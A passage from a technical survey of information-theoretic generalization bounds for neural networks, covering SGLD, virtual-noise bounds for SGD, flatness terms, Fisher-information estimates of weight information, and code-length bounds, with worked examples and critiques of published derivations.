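The CIFAR-10 figure of 72 points may be too low. A fair coin flip contains ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information, so a forecaster who ends up certain about almost every pair must have accumulated an average penalty of at least that much. A penalty of 0.69 nats corresponds to a bound of 118 points. Either the test remained undecided for more pairs than the reported vanishing error suggests, or the simulation underestimated the average penalty inside the square root.

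### Batches and large gradients

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Bassi and colleagues (2020), in *On Random Subset Generalization Error Bounds and the Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, extended the test to small batches. Only steps whose batch includes the uncertain example contribute, and b replaces n in each step's contribution. This makes large gradients a problem again. With b = 1 in the running example and ‖ζ‖² = 2, the first use of the example contributes 62.5 nats.

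The cost is so high because the forecaster bets on a point halfway between two well-separated possibilities, where the weights will almost certainly not land. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues let the forecaster bet on both instead, with a mixture of two Gaussians weighted by the current probabilities. If a is the divergence between the two Gaussians, the step then costs at most

−ln(p + (1 − p)·e^(−a))

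This limit never exceeds −ln p, which is 0.69 nats at even odds. When the two gradients are similar, the limit is about twice the penalty for the halfway forecast, and at even odds the two are equal at a ≈ 2.4. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues therefore take the smaller value at every step. Strictly, the forecaster must choose a forecast before knowing which candidate is correct, whereas their formula uses the one with the smaller penalty for the actual outcome.

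The mixture keeps the bound finite even without noise. The first step that uses the uncertain example then reveals which candidate it was, which adds 0.69 nats, and later steps add nothing. The resulting bound on the gap is 1.18, which is vacuous for error rates because they can't differ by more than 1.

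## Ordinary SGD, virtual noise and flatness

Engineers rarely inject noise during training, and without it I(S;W) is typically infinite for continuous data. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2021) leaves SGD unchanged and adds Gaussian noise to the weights only in the proof. The noisy weights contain finite information about the dataset, so Xu and Raginsky's inequality applies to them. The proof then adds a term for the difference between the noisy weights and the real ones. In this section, σ² is the variance of this virtual noise in each weight at each step, and R is the sub-Gaussian constant of the loss.

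### Noise that exists only in the proof

Alongside the real path of SGD, the proof defines a second one from the same starting point:

W̃ₜ = W̃ₜ₋₁ − ηgₜ + ξₜ

Here ξₜ is fresh Gaussian noise, and gₜ is the gradient that SGD computed at its real weights Wₜ₋₁. In SGLD the noise changes where the next gradient is computed, but here it only accumulates. After T steps W̃_T is therefore W_T plus Gaussian noise of variance Tσ² in each weight. Adding and subtracting the losses at W̃_T gives

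gap of W_T = gap of W̃_T + E[L_S(W̃_T) − L_S(W_T)] − E[L(W̃_T) − L(W_T)]

The gap of W̃_T is at most √(2R²·I(S;W̃_T)/n). The other two terms compare how much the noise raises the training loss with how much it raises the population loss. They are small if the final weights lie in a flat region, where moving the weights hardly changes the loss.

The chain rule again splits the information into steps, with one complication. A forecaster who sees only the noisy weights doesn't know where SGD computed its gradient. Suppose the forecaster predicts the population gradient at the noisy weights. Each step then adds at most

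(η²/σ²)·E[V + Γ]

nats. V is the squared distance between the batch gradient and the population gradient at the real weights. Γ, the gradient sensitivity, is the squared change in the population gradient when the accumulated noise moves the weights. The theorem of Neu and colleagues has twice this amount, because their proof compares the run with a second, independent run.

More noise does not reduce the sensitivity part. By step t the accumulated noise has a variance of about tσ², so Γ is roughly tσ² times the sum of the squared curvatures, and the σ² cancels. Suppose the population loss has a curvature of 10 in one direction and none in the others. With η = 0.01, the sensitivity part alone adds 125,000 nats over 5,000 steps, enough to make the bound vacuous in the running example.

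Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, removed this part by using a cruder forecast. Their forecast for step t is a single vector, E[gₜ], the average gradient at that step over datasets and runs. It doesn't involve the noisy weights, so the sensitivity disappears, and each step adds at most

(d/2) ln(1 + η²Vₜ/(dσ²)) ≤ η²Vₜ/(2σ²), where Vₜ = E‖gₜ − E[gₜ]‖²

This has the same form as the gradient-variance bound for SGLD. A constant is a poor forecast early in training, when gradients are large and differ between runs. In a test with 20 runs on a tenth of MNIST, Vₜ began much larger than the variance used by Neu and colleagues, but the two became almost equal as the gradients shrank later in training. The sensitivity keeps growing with the accumulated noise, so Wang and Mao's bound is tighter if training lasts long enough.

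### Choosing the noise level

The noise is Gaussian with mean zero, so to second order it raises the training loss by half its variance times the trace of the Hessian H, the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each weight. Wang and Mao also assume that the noise does not lower the population loss on average, which lets them drop that term. The bound becomes

gap ≤ √((R²η²/(nσ²))·ΣₜVₜ) + (Tσ²/2)·tr(H)

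The two parts are called the trajectory term and the flatness term. Raising σ shrinks the trajectory term, because the noise hides more of the information in the gradients, but it also moves the weights further, which enlarges the flatness term.

The table uses n = 50,000 and η = 0.01 as before, with 5,000 steps, Vₜ = 0.1 and tr(H) = 10. The 0-1 loss has no useful Hessian, so the example assumes a smooth loss between 0 and 1, for which R = 1/2.

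| σ | Trajectory term | Flatness term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.00 | 0.006 | 1.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.53 |
| 0.0022 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 2.50 | 2.55 |

If we write the bound as A/σ + Bσ², setting the derivative to zero gives σ³ = A/(2B). At that noise level the trajectory term is exactly twice the flatness term, and the bound is

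(3/2)·(R²η²T·ΣₜVₜ·tr(H)/n)^(1/3)

The bound holds for every fixed σ, so users don't have to choose a noise level before training, whereas users of SGLD do. Neu and colleagues describe the two methods as incurring the same penalty in different places. Real noise raises the training loss of SGLD, while virtual noise leaves the training loss unchanged but adds sensitivity terms to the bound.

The best noise level can be large compared with the initial weights. In the example, the noise accumulates to a standard deviation of 0.15 in every weight by the end of training, whereas a common initialization scheme gives the weights in a layer with 512 inputs a standard deviation of only 0.06. The second-order approximation may fail for noise this large, and without it the flatness term has no simple formula.

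### Following the gap across networks

Wang and Mao computed their bound for a network with one hidden layer on MNIST and for AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They varied the networks' width and the share of random labels, and in every case the bound followed the trend of the measured gap. The bound fell as the networks became wider, whereas classical bounds based on parameter counts rise. For two-layer networks with fixed output weights and squared loss, they also showed that the trace of the Hessian equals the fraction of active hidden units, so the bound does not depend explicitly on the number of weights.

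These values are estimates, not guarantees. Wang and Mao fixed the starting weights and estimated Vₜ from the spread of gradients within one batch, which leaves out how gradients differ between datasets. They set R to half the range of losses observed during training.

With noisy labels, the gradient variance fell at first, while training and test accuracy rose together. It then rose as the two accuracies separated, and fell again once the network had memorized the labels. Wang and Mao used this pattern to design a clipping rule. If the gradient is longer than it was a set number of steps earlier, the rule cuts it to a tenth of that earlier length. With 20% random labels on MNIST, test accuracy stayed at about 80%, which is close to the best possible because the test labels had the same noise. The rule brought no significant improvement with clean labels.

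The flatness term also motivated a training method that minimizes a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss at randomly perturbed weights. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, this method raised the test accuracy of one convolutional network from 72.2% to 75.1%. This is good evidence that looking for flat regions helps, but it doesn't show that the bound is tight.

### The wrong trend with batch size

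Smaller batches often lead to flatter solutions and better test performance. For Wang and Mao's bound they have two opposite effects, because flatter solutions shrink the flatness term while noisier gradients enlarge the trajectory term. A short calculation shows which effect should win. Suppose a network trains for E passes with batches of size b, and sampling noise dominates the gradient variance. Then T = En/b and Vₜ = v/b, where v is the variance of a single example's gradient, and the optimized bound is

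(3/2)·(R²η²E²n·v·tr(H))^(1/3) / b

Halving the batch size doubles the bound unless the trace of the Hessian, or v, falls to an eighth of its value. The formula also has n in the numerator. With the number of passes, the learning rate and the batch size fixed, more data means more steps, and the bound gets worse unless the gradients or the curvature shrink.

Neu and colleagues had noticed the problem with batch size in their bound. For smooth losses and a single pass through the data, they obtain a rate of 1/√n with batches of about √n examples. With small batches the rate slows to n^(−1/3), and even that requires a learning rate as small as 1/n. They acknowledge that this contradicts experience and that their analysis does not explain why SGD would reach solutions that generalize well.

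In *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by training ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with a range of batch sizes and learning rates. As the batch size fell, the true generalization gap fell but Wang and Mao's bound rose. The flatness term followed the gap to some extent, so the mismatch came from the trajectory term. Peng and colleagues point out that gradient variance reflects flatness only indirectly, because it approximates the trace of the Hessian only under extra conditions, such as a training loss near zero.

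The flatness term also had problems. Strictly, it contains the difference between the training and population Hessians, but Wang and Mao's assumption lets them ignore the population Hessian. Peng and colleagues estimated the population Hessian from held-out images and found that its trace was orders of magnitude larger than that of the training Hessian. The solutions were therefore flat for the training images but much sharper for new ones. Using the full difference makes the flatness term negative, and optimizing σ then sends the bound to minus infinity, which is clearly wrong. Peng and colleagues suspect that the second-order approximation is the cause. The best virtual noise for Wang and Mao's bound had a variance of about 0.000015 per step, which over some 10,000 steps adds up to a standard deviation of about 0.4 in each weight.

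### Fitting the noise to the loss

Noise of equal size in every direction ignores the shape of the loss. In a trained network the loss is typically steep along a few directions and nearly flat along the rest, so a better proof would put most of the noise in the flat directions. Neu and colleagues allow this by giving the noise an arbitrary covariance matrix Σ. One of their results applies to any algorithm and uses only its final weights:

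gap ≤ √((R²/n)·E[(W − W′)ᵀΣ⁻¹(W − W′)]) + flatness term for Σ

Here W′ is the result of training on an independent dataset. The bound holds for every fixed Σ, including the best one.

Choosing Σ freely also answers a common objection to flatness, which is that it can differ between weights that compute the same function. In the network f(x) = w₂w₁x, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same predictions, but at a perfect fit under squared loss the trace of the Hessian is about 50 times larger for the second pair. The flatness term therefore differs between the two pairs if both weights get equal noise, but not if Σ is rescaled along with the weights.

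Neu and colleagues expected the bound on the final weights to be much weaker than their main result. But for ResNet-18, Peng and colleagues found that even the version of this bound with equal noise in all directions had a trajectory term of about 0.01, compared with about 1 for Wang and Mao's bound. SGD's steps partly cancel out, so a sum over steps includes movement that isn't reflected in the final weights.

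The matrix Σ still has to be the same for every run. Partohaghighi (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise*, lets the covariance at each step depend on the earlier weights, batches and gradients of the real run, but not on the current batch or anything later. For example, it could follow a running average of squared gradients, like the one the Adam optimizer uses. Given the past, the noise is still Gaussian with a known covariance, so the argument for a single step still holds.

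The difficulty lies in the reference distribution. The past of the run depends on the dataset, so the covariance does too, and a reference distribution that must not depend on the dataset generally cannot use it. If the reference uses a different covariance, the bound includes the KL divergence between two Gaussians of different shapes. When both have equal variance in all directions, with ratio r, that costs

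(d/2)·(r − 1 − ln r)

nats per step. For a million weights, a mismatch of 1% in the variance costs 25 nats. Over 5,000 steps this comes to 124,000 nats, enough to make the bound vacuous in the running example. The cost disappears if the forecaster can work out the covariance without the dataset, for instance because it was fixed in advance or depends only on the noisy path so far. Partohaghighi offers the result mainly as an extension of the theory, with a numerical illustration of the trade-off.

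### A shift chosen separately for each run

Peng and colleagues see two drawbacks in a shared Σ. First, different runs end in places with different sharp directions, so a single matrix has to be a compromise. Second, Σ is hard to estimate, because for a million weights it has about half a trillion free entries and researchers can do only a few training runs. The best Σ for six runs would put noise only in the directions in which those six differ. A seventh run would differ in some other direction too, so the computed bound would be too optimistic.

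Their remedy is to choose the perturbation after seeing the run. They first shift the weights by a vector that may depend on everything in the run, including the dataset, the order of the batches and all the gradients, even later ones. They call the shifted path the omniscient trajectory. They then add ordinary virtual noise to the shifted weights. The resulting bound has three parts:

- A trajectory term, which measures how much the shifted runs still differ from the average run.
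- A penalty term for the shift, equal to the change it causes in the training loss minus the change it causes in the population loss.
- A flatness term for the noise, evaluated at the shifted weights.

A shift that depends on the dataset can still reduce the information if it pulls the results of different runs together. If every dataset led to the same shifted weights, those weights would reveal nothing about the dataset. Peng and colleagues therefore pull each run's final weights towards the average over runs, mostly along flat directions, where the move changes the loss little. Ignoring a correction for the gradient, the shift covers a fraction

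2λC / (2λC + h)

of the distance along a direction with curvature h. C is computed from R, n and the trace of the Hessian, and λ is a free setting that controls how hard to pull.

For each combination of settings, they trained six ResNet-18 networks from the same starting weights, each on a different sixth of the CIFAR-10 training images. They measured the gap in cross-entropy, capped at 12 ln 10 ≈ 27.6 so that R is finite. They excluded settings where training accuracy stayed below 95%. For each network, they computed the average from the other five, and they estimated the population quantities from held-out images.

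With λ = 10⁹ the bound was only a few per cent above the true gap. It followed the gap as Peng and colleagues varied batch size, learning rate, amount of training data, label noise, width, depth and weight decay. Some of the older bounds did not reflect the improvement from stronger weight decay. The trajectory term was about 10⁻⁸, down from about 0.01 in the bound on the final weights. It now moved in the right direction with batch size, but still in the wrong direction with learning rate. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because larger steps scatter the final weights more, which outweighs the gain in flatness.

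### What the tight bound measures

Peng and colleagues report that the trajectory and flatness terms almost vanish in these experiments and that the penalty term makes up most of the bound. They consider its heavy reliance on population gradients the main limitation of their result. The tightness of the bound follows from the formula for the shift. For any Hessian trace between 1 and 10,000, C lies between about 0.4 and 9 in this experiment. With λ = 10⁹, the shift therefore covers all but about a millionth of the distance to the average, even along a direction with a curvature of 1,000. Because the shift is almost complete in both flat and sharp directions, all runs end up at nearly the same point, the average weights W̄.

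At that point the penalty term is

E[L_S(W̄) − L_S(W)] − E[L(W̄) − L(W)]

W̄ is the same for every dataset, so its expected generalization gap is zero and the two terms with W̄ cancel. This leaves E[L(W) − L_S(W)], which is the generalization gap of W itself. In the limit of large λ, the bound is therefore trivial, because it equals the gap plus a term close to zero.

A bound of this kind will follow the gap under any change of settings, whether or not flatness or information is related to the gap. In one test, Peng and colleagues rescaled the weights of small MNIST networks after training and counted only correctly classified test images. For some scales, both the measured gap and the bound became negative, which would be impossible for a bound made only of Xu and Raginsky's square root.

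Computing the bound also takes six networks and held-out images, whereas one network and the same images are enough to estimate directly how much higher that network's loss is on new data. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound cannot certify a network from its training data alone. The shift is more useful in theory, where it gives a guarantee of order 1/√n for gradient descent on a class of convex problems.

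For deep networks, only a geometric account of the gap remains. Peng and colleagues expand the penalty term to second order and find that it depends on how far independently trained networks scatter around their average, with each direction weighted by its curvature. By this account, networks generalize well if changing the dataset moves the final weights mainly along flat directions, a claim that can be tested without the mutual information.

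## Approximating the information with Gaussians and Fisher information

Every bound so far either needs injected noise or adds terms to compensate for virtual noise. Some researchers instead approximate I(S;W) for ordinary SGD. Their approximation lacks the bounds' guarantee, but computing it takes little more than one extra pass through the data. They treat the weights as Gaussian and use the Fisher information matrix to measure how far the weights move.

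### Fisher information and flatness

A classifier with weights w gives each label y a probability p_w(y|x) for the input x. Its Fisher information matrix is

F = E[∇ln p_w(y|x) · ∇ln p_w(y|x)ᵀ]

The Fisher information matrix F is computed using inputs from the data and labels drawn from the network's own predictions. It describes how fast those predictions change with the weights. If the weights move by a small vector δ, the average KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½δᵀFδ.

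The Hessian H of the cross-entropy loss equals the Fisher information matrix F plus a term that vanishes when the network fits every training label. H and F are therefore nearly equal at well-fitted weights, so low Fisher information there means a flat minimum. F has no negative eigenvalues, even away from a minimum, where H can have them.

A third matrix, C, uses the same formula as F but with the true labels. Many researchers call it the empirical Fisher and substitute it for F. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*, object that C measures gradient noise while F measures curvature, and that the two agree only under special conditions. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, add that C goes to zero once a network fits its training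 data, while the Hessian generally does not.

For instance, if a classifier with two classes and one output score gives an example's correct label a probability of 0.9, that example contributes 0.09 to F and 0.01 to C, apart from a shared factor. At a probability of 0.99, it contributes 0.0099 to F and 0.0001 to C, so its contribution to F falls by a factor of about nine and its contribution to C by a factor of 100.

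### From two Gaussians to a sum of squares

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck*, start from I(S;W) as the average KL divergence between P(W|S) and P(W). They assume that both are Gaussian, with means θ_S and θ₀ and covariances Σ_S and Σ₀. The divergence is then

½[ln(det Σ₀/det Σ_S) − d + (θ_S − θ₀)ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(θ_S − θ₀) + tr(Σ₀⁻¹Σ_S)]

They print the ratio of determinants upside down, but this doesn't affect the result because the next step drops that term. They then assume that the covariances are proportional, Σ_S = cΣ₀. With this assumption, the logarithm and the trace depend only on c and d, so they treat both terms as constants and keep only the squared distance between the means.

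That distance requires Σ₀, the spread of trained weights across datasets. With one dataset, a statistician could use the bootstrap: draw n examples from the dataset with replacement, retrain, and repeat many times. To avoid the retraining, Wang and colleagues use influence functions, which estimate how the minimum of the training loss moves when one example counts for more or less. Removing example j moves it by about H⁻¹∇ℓⱼ/n. Adding up such shifts over random resamples gives

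Σ₀ ≈ H⁻¹CH⁻¹/n ≈ F⁻¹/n

where the last step replaces both H and C with F. The estimate becomes

Ĩ = n·ΔθᵀFΔθ, with Δθ = θ_S − θ₀

For a million weights F has a trillion entries, but the program never has to build it. It averages squared inner products instead:

Ĩ = (n/T)·Σₜ(Δθᵀgₜ)²

The published algorithm first trains the network with ordinary SGD to get the weights θ₀. It then trains for one more epoch, stores the T batch gradients gₜ, and sets Δθ to a running average of the weights minus θ₀. As printed, the running average is a root mean square, which is never negative, so a weight that stays at −0.1 counts as having moved by 0.2.

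| Step | What it discards |
|---|---|
| Gaussian P(W\|S) and P(W) | Runs that end in separate minima, and the infinite information of deterministic training |
| Proportional covariances | The ratio of training noise to the spread between datasets |
| Influence functions | Jumps to a different minimum, and training that has not converged |
| F in place of H and C | The difference between curvature and gradient noise |
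| Drift over one epoch | The distance from the average over datasets |
| Batch gradients with true labels | The Fisher matrix itself, since these gradients estimate a version of C |

### Why the result is not a number of nats

Wang and colleagues describe their estimate as proportional to I(S;W), with an unknown constant. That constant is enough to rule out using the estimate in Xu and Raginsky's inequality, which requires the value of I(S;W) in nats.

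A short calculation shows that even proportionality fails under the Gaussian assumptions. The total covariance Σ₀ is the covariance for one dataset, cΣ₀, plus the spread of the means, which must therefore be (1 − c)Σ₀. The squared distance then averages (1 − c)d for any data and any labels, and the whole divergence comes to

I(S;W) = (d/2)·ln(1/c)

For a million weights, lowering c from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the information, from 2.3 to 4.6 million nats, but raises the squared distance by only 1%. As c approaches zero, the information grows without bound, while the squared distance approaches d. Most of the information then comes from the term that the derivation drops as a constant.

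The derivation also defines Σ₀ as the spread of the means alone, so the squared distance averages exactly d, the number of weights. If the program computed every quantity as defined, the estimate would always equal d, whether the labels are true or random. Any differences between networks must come from the later approximations.

To first order, Δθᵀgₜ is the change in the loss on batch t when the weights move by Δθ, so the program's estimate is n times the mean squared change in batch loss caused by the drift. With n = 50,000 examples, a typical change of 0.01 gives an estimate of 5, and a change of 0.1 gives 500.

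### Experiments with the estimator

Wang and colleagues first tracked the estimate during training on MNIST, using a network with 512 hidden units and the Adam optimizer. With linear, tanh, ReLU and sigmoid units, it rose sharply within the first several iterations and then fell slowly. They interpret this as a fitting phase followed by a compression phase. Earlier researchers had looked for such phases in the information that hidden layers contain about their inputs, but others found compression there only with saturating units such as tanh. Among networks with one to four layers, the estimate rose and fell faster in deeper ones. In the deepest network, it rose again at the end of training, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

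A product of growing displacement and shrinking gradients will rise and then fall even without compression. Suppose a single weight starts at 0 and follows the gradient of ½(w − 1)², a loss that is the same for every dataset. The weight never contains information about any dataset, yet the squared product of its displacement and gradient rises from 0 to 1/16 when the weight is halfway to 1, then falls back to 0. Kunstner and colleagues' point about true-label gradients also predicts the late fall, since these gradients vanish as the network fits its data.

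The other experiments compare trained networks:

- **Label noise.** For a two-layer network on CIFAR-10, the estimate grew with the share of random labels, as test accuracy fell and training accuracy hardly changed. With entirely random labels, more examples meant lower training accuracy, a smaller gap and a lower estimate.
- **Width.** On MNIST, about 32 hidden units were nearly enough to fit the training set, but wider networks generalized better. The estimate fell with the test error, whereas the norm of the weights kept rising.
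- **Batch size.** With the same learning rate and number of updates, batches of 16 gave the smallest gap and also the lowest estimate.

The batch-size comparison is hard to interpret because batch size affects the estimate even if the information stays the same. The variance of the gradient noise is proportional to 1/b, where b is the batch size, and larger batches mean fewer steps per epoch.

Finally, Wang and colleagues used the estimate as a regularizer. They added to the loss a penalty on the Fisher-weighted distance from θ₀, and trained with Langevin noise. They used VGG, a convolutional network, with two blocks removed to save memory. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the half-width of the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

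| Dataset | Plain SGD | With weight decay | With dropout | With the information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.03 (0.57) | 77.13 (0.53) | 78.95 (0.60) | 80.19 (0.42) |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.07 (0.44) | 50.84 (0.71) | 52.34 (0.66) | 56.47 (0.62) |
| STL10 | 54.31 (0.65) | 55.30 (0.68) | 56.35 (0.78) | 58.83 (0.75) |
| SVHN | 93.57 (0.67) | 93.60 (0.68) | 93.61 (0.76) | 93.88 (0.88) |

The penalty helped on the first three datasets, but the difference on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, is within random variation. The experiment does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the Langevin noise used with it. Wang and colleagues tuned the noise scale and the strength of the penalty but fixed the dropout rate at 0.1, so dropout might have performed better at another rate.

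### Does the correlation explain anything?

The estimate moved with the generalization gap as label noise, width and batch size varied. This is weak evidence that information in the weights explains generalization, because the computed quantity differs so much from I(S;W). Anything built from gradients would also be expected to respond to label noise. The gradient-norm bound of Li and colleagues ranks true and random labels in the same order, and it has a proof. The VGG results are closer to a causal test, but they show that a training method works, and it could work for reasons other than its effect on information in the weights.

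A related formula from statistics gives a clearer idea of when such correlations hold. The covariance H⁻¹CH⁻¹/n also describes how trained weights scatter around the minimum of the population loss. To second order, this scatter raises the population loss by tr(H⁻¹C)/(2n) on average. The training loss at its own minimum is lower by the same amount than at the population minimum, so

gap ≈ tr(H⁻¹C)/n

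This is Takeuchi's information criterion (1976), which predicts the gap without using mutual information. In the earlier example of averaging Gaussian vectors under squared loss, H is 2 times the identity matrix and C is 4v times the identity, where v is the variance of each coordinate. The criterion gives 2vd/n, which is exactly the true gap, even though I(S;W) is infinite.

The example also supports Thomas and colleagues' argument that curvature alone cannot predict the gap, since H is the same for every v but the gap is proportional to v. Curvature describes the effect of a difference between training data and new data, and gradient noise describes the size of that difference. Replacing both H and C with F, as Wang and colleagues do in their derivation, reduces the criterion to d/n, the number of weights per example.

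Thomas and colleagues tested the criterion only on very small networks. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) tested it on more than 5,000 networks in *Takeuchi's Information Criterion as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*. The networks covered 12 architectures and four datasets, and the largest had about 134 million weights. The researchers had to approximate the matrices, because computing the exact value would take nearly 200 terabytes of memory even for a small 8-layer ResNet. The criterion correlated well with the gap when networks were close to the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a very wide network behaves like a linear function of its weights. Outside that regime, the correlation disappeared.

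The theory predicts this failure. The criterion assumes a single minimum and an invertible curvature matrix. Ordinary networks have many equivalent minima, because swapping two hidden units doesn't change the function the network computes, and their Fisher matrices are degenerate. Wang and colleagues' derivation also inverts the Fisher matrix. For a network with a million weights and the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training examples in ten classes, the Fisher matrix of the training set has at most 450,000 nonzero eigenvalues, so it has no inverse. A correlation found in small, wide networks may therefore not hold in others.

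The criterion can be a useful proxy even if it isn't an explanation. Naganuma and colleagues used it to decide which trials to stop early in a search for good training settings, and they discarded fewer promising candidates than when they used validation loss.

### The information in one example

The squared distance ΔθᵀFΔθ has a clearer meaning when Δθ is the effect of removing one training example. Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Informativeness of Samples with Smooth Unique Information*, compare the weights w from the full dataset with the weights w₋ᵢ from training without example i. For deterministic training the KL divergence between the two outcomes is infinite, so they add Gaussian noise of covariance Σ to the final weights, which gives

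½(w − w₋ᵢ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(w − w₋ᵢ)

This quantity is called the smooth sample information. Its average over datasets is an upper bound, in nats, on the information that the noisy weights contain about example i when the other examples are known. The bound applies to the noisy weights and requires Σ to be fixed in advance. In the averaging example with d = 1,000, n = 50,000 and noise as large as the sampling error, the formula gives 0.01 nats, which matches the exact value.

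A second version adds noise of variance σ² to the network's outputs instead of its weights. It equals the mean squared change in the outputs divided by 2σ², or approximately (w − w₋ᵢ)ᵀF(w − w₋ᵢ)/(2σ²). Weight changes that don't affect the predictions no longer count. Harutyunyan and colleagues set σ = 1, so only the relative sizes of the values in their experiments are meaningful.

Replacing the network with its linear approximation around the starting weights avoids retraining once per example, because the effect of removing an example can be calculated for the approximation. These estimates were checked against actual retraining on tasks with 1,000 examples. The table shows the correlation between the estimated and actual size of the change in predictions, without weight decay.

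| Network | Linear approximation | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Wide fully connected, MNIST, from scratch | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST, from scratch | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Pretrained ResNet-18, cats and dogs | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Pretrained ResNet-50, cats and dogs | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The linear approximation works for very wide or pretrained networks but fails for the small convolutional one. Wang and colleagues' derivation depends on influence functions, which are accurate for the wide network but much less accurate for the others.

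The scores identify unusual examples well. When Harutyunyan and colleagues gave 10% of the examples wrong labels, those examples scored higher on average. In a pet class of 4,000 dogs and 200 cats, the cats scored higher. When the task was to tell handwritten fours from nines, removing the lowest-scoring examples had little effect on test accuracy. But when more than 80% of the examples were removed, removing the lowest-scoring ones lowered accuracy more than removing the highest-scoring ones, because the few examples left included some outliers instead of being mostly typical.

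Adding these scores does not give the information in a whole dataset. If a dataset contains two copies of an example, removing one may change almost nothing, so both get low scores even if the network depends on at least one being present.

### Information as a code length

Achille, Paolini and Soatto, in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, define the information in the weights without assuming anything about how training varies. They pick a reference distribution P before seeing the data. After training they look for the distribution Q that minimizes

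E_Q[total training loss] + κ·D(Q‖P)

The information in the weights at level κ is D(Q‖P) for the Q that minimizes the expected training loss plus κ D(Q‖P). Q is a choice of code, and its width determines how precisely each weight is stored. At κ = 1, this sum is the number of nats needed to describe the training labels and the weights together. A larger κ increases the penalty for storing weights precisely.

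Let P be Gaussian with standard deviation λ in every weight, and let Q be a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. In a direction where the total loss has curvature h, the best variance is κ/(h + κ/λ²), and the direction costs

½[ln(1 + r) − r/(1 + r)] + w²/(2λ²) nats, with r = λ²h/κ

where w is the trained value in that direction. Take n = 50,000, λ = 0.1 and κ = 1. If the average loss has a curvature of 10, then h = 500,000, and the code must fix the weight to within about 0.0014. The precision costs 3.8 nats. If the average loss has a curvature of 0.000001, a width of 0.1 is enough and the precision costs almost nothing. Flat minima thus have short codes, apart from the w²/(2λ²) term.

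Different choices of P and Q give different measures. If P is P(W) and Q is P(W|S), the average divergence is I(S;W). If P is a very wide Gaussian, the part of the divergence that depends on the shape of the minimum is half the log-determinant of H, or of F if the network fits its training data.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Achille, Paolini and Soatto found that the trace of F after 30 epochs was much lower with small batches, and also lower when they trained on fewer of the ten classes. They explain the batch size result with a formula for how quickly noisy training escapes from a sharp minimum. The formula assumes equal noise in every direction, but SGD's noise varies with direction, so they rely on later extensions and on experiments to apply it to SGD.

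They also connect the weights with the network's response to new inputs. If slightly perturbing the weights hardly changes the loss, the network cannot be relying on details of its activations that the perturbations would destroy. Low Fisher information in the weights therefore limits how much the activations can usefully retain about an input. An earlier form of this result comes from *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017), by Achille and Soatto. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses it in a PAC-Bayesian argument for networks that predict human-readable concepts before they predict a label. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) disputes the emphasis on storage and argues that what matters is how much stored information reaches the predictions.

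D(Q‖P), unlike Wang and colleagues' estimate, can be used in a PAC-Bayesian bound, as long as P does not depend on the data and the bound is applied to weights drawn from Q. The bound is usually too large to be useful. When P is infinitely wide, the divergence is defined only up to an additive constant, and *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* acknowledges that this makes the bound vacuous.

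A proper Gaussian P can also be a poor choice. In a toy problem, Achille, Paolini and Soatto fitted a single weight to the mean of 100 Gaussian samples, through a function that gave the loss many equivalent minima. The best Gaussian P gave between 4,000 and 5,000 nats, while the mutual information, with Gaussian noise added to the trained weight, was about 4 nats. For 100 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, 4 nats would limit the gap to at most 0.14, but 4,000 nats would give no useful limit. Smaller batches lowered both numbers, so the Gaussian estimate was still a reasonable guide to whether the mutual information rose or fell.

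If the code for a real network's weights is not much shorter than the list of training labels, the weights could be storing the labels. Encoding the CIFAR-10 training labels takes about 115,000 nats. Achille, Paolini and Soatto concede that a typical network's millions of weights need a far longer description than its labels do.

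## Counting bits with projected, quantized and compressed weights

A network has a shorter description if it has fewer weights or stores each one less precisely. The length of that description bounds I(S;W) without any assumption about noise, gradients or curvature. If the weights can take only finitely many values, then

I(S;W) = H(W) − H(W|S) ≤ H(W) ≤ average code length of W

The first inequality holds because the entropy of a discrete variable is never negative. The second is Shannon's limit on codes, which applies to any code that is fixed before anyone sees the data and in which no codeword is the beginning of another. The bound is finite even when training is deterministic.

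For n = 50,000 and the 0-1 loss, the bound on the gap becomes vacuous at 100,000 nats, or about 144,000 bits.

| Trained values | Bits each | Limit on I(S;W) | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 16 | 110,000,000 nats | 33 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 | 6,900,000 nats | 8.3 |
| 18,000 | 8 | 100,000 nats | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 5,500 nats | 0.24 |
| 180 | 8 | 1,000 nats | 0.10 |

Rounding alone cannot rescue a network with ten million weights. The number of trained values has to come down as well.

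A code also gives a guarantee for a single network. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, start from a standard result of this kind. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability 1 − δ, every model w with a code length of c(w) nats satisfies

L(w) − L_S(w) ≤ √((c(w) + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

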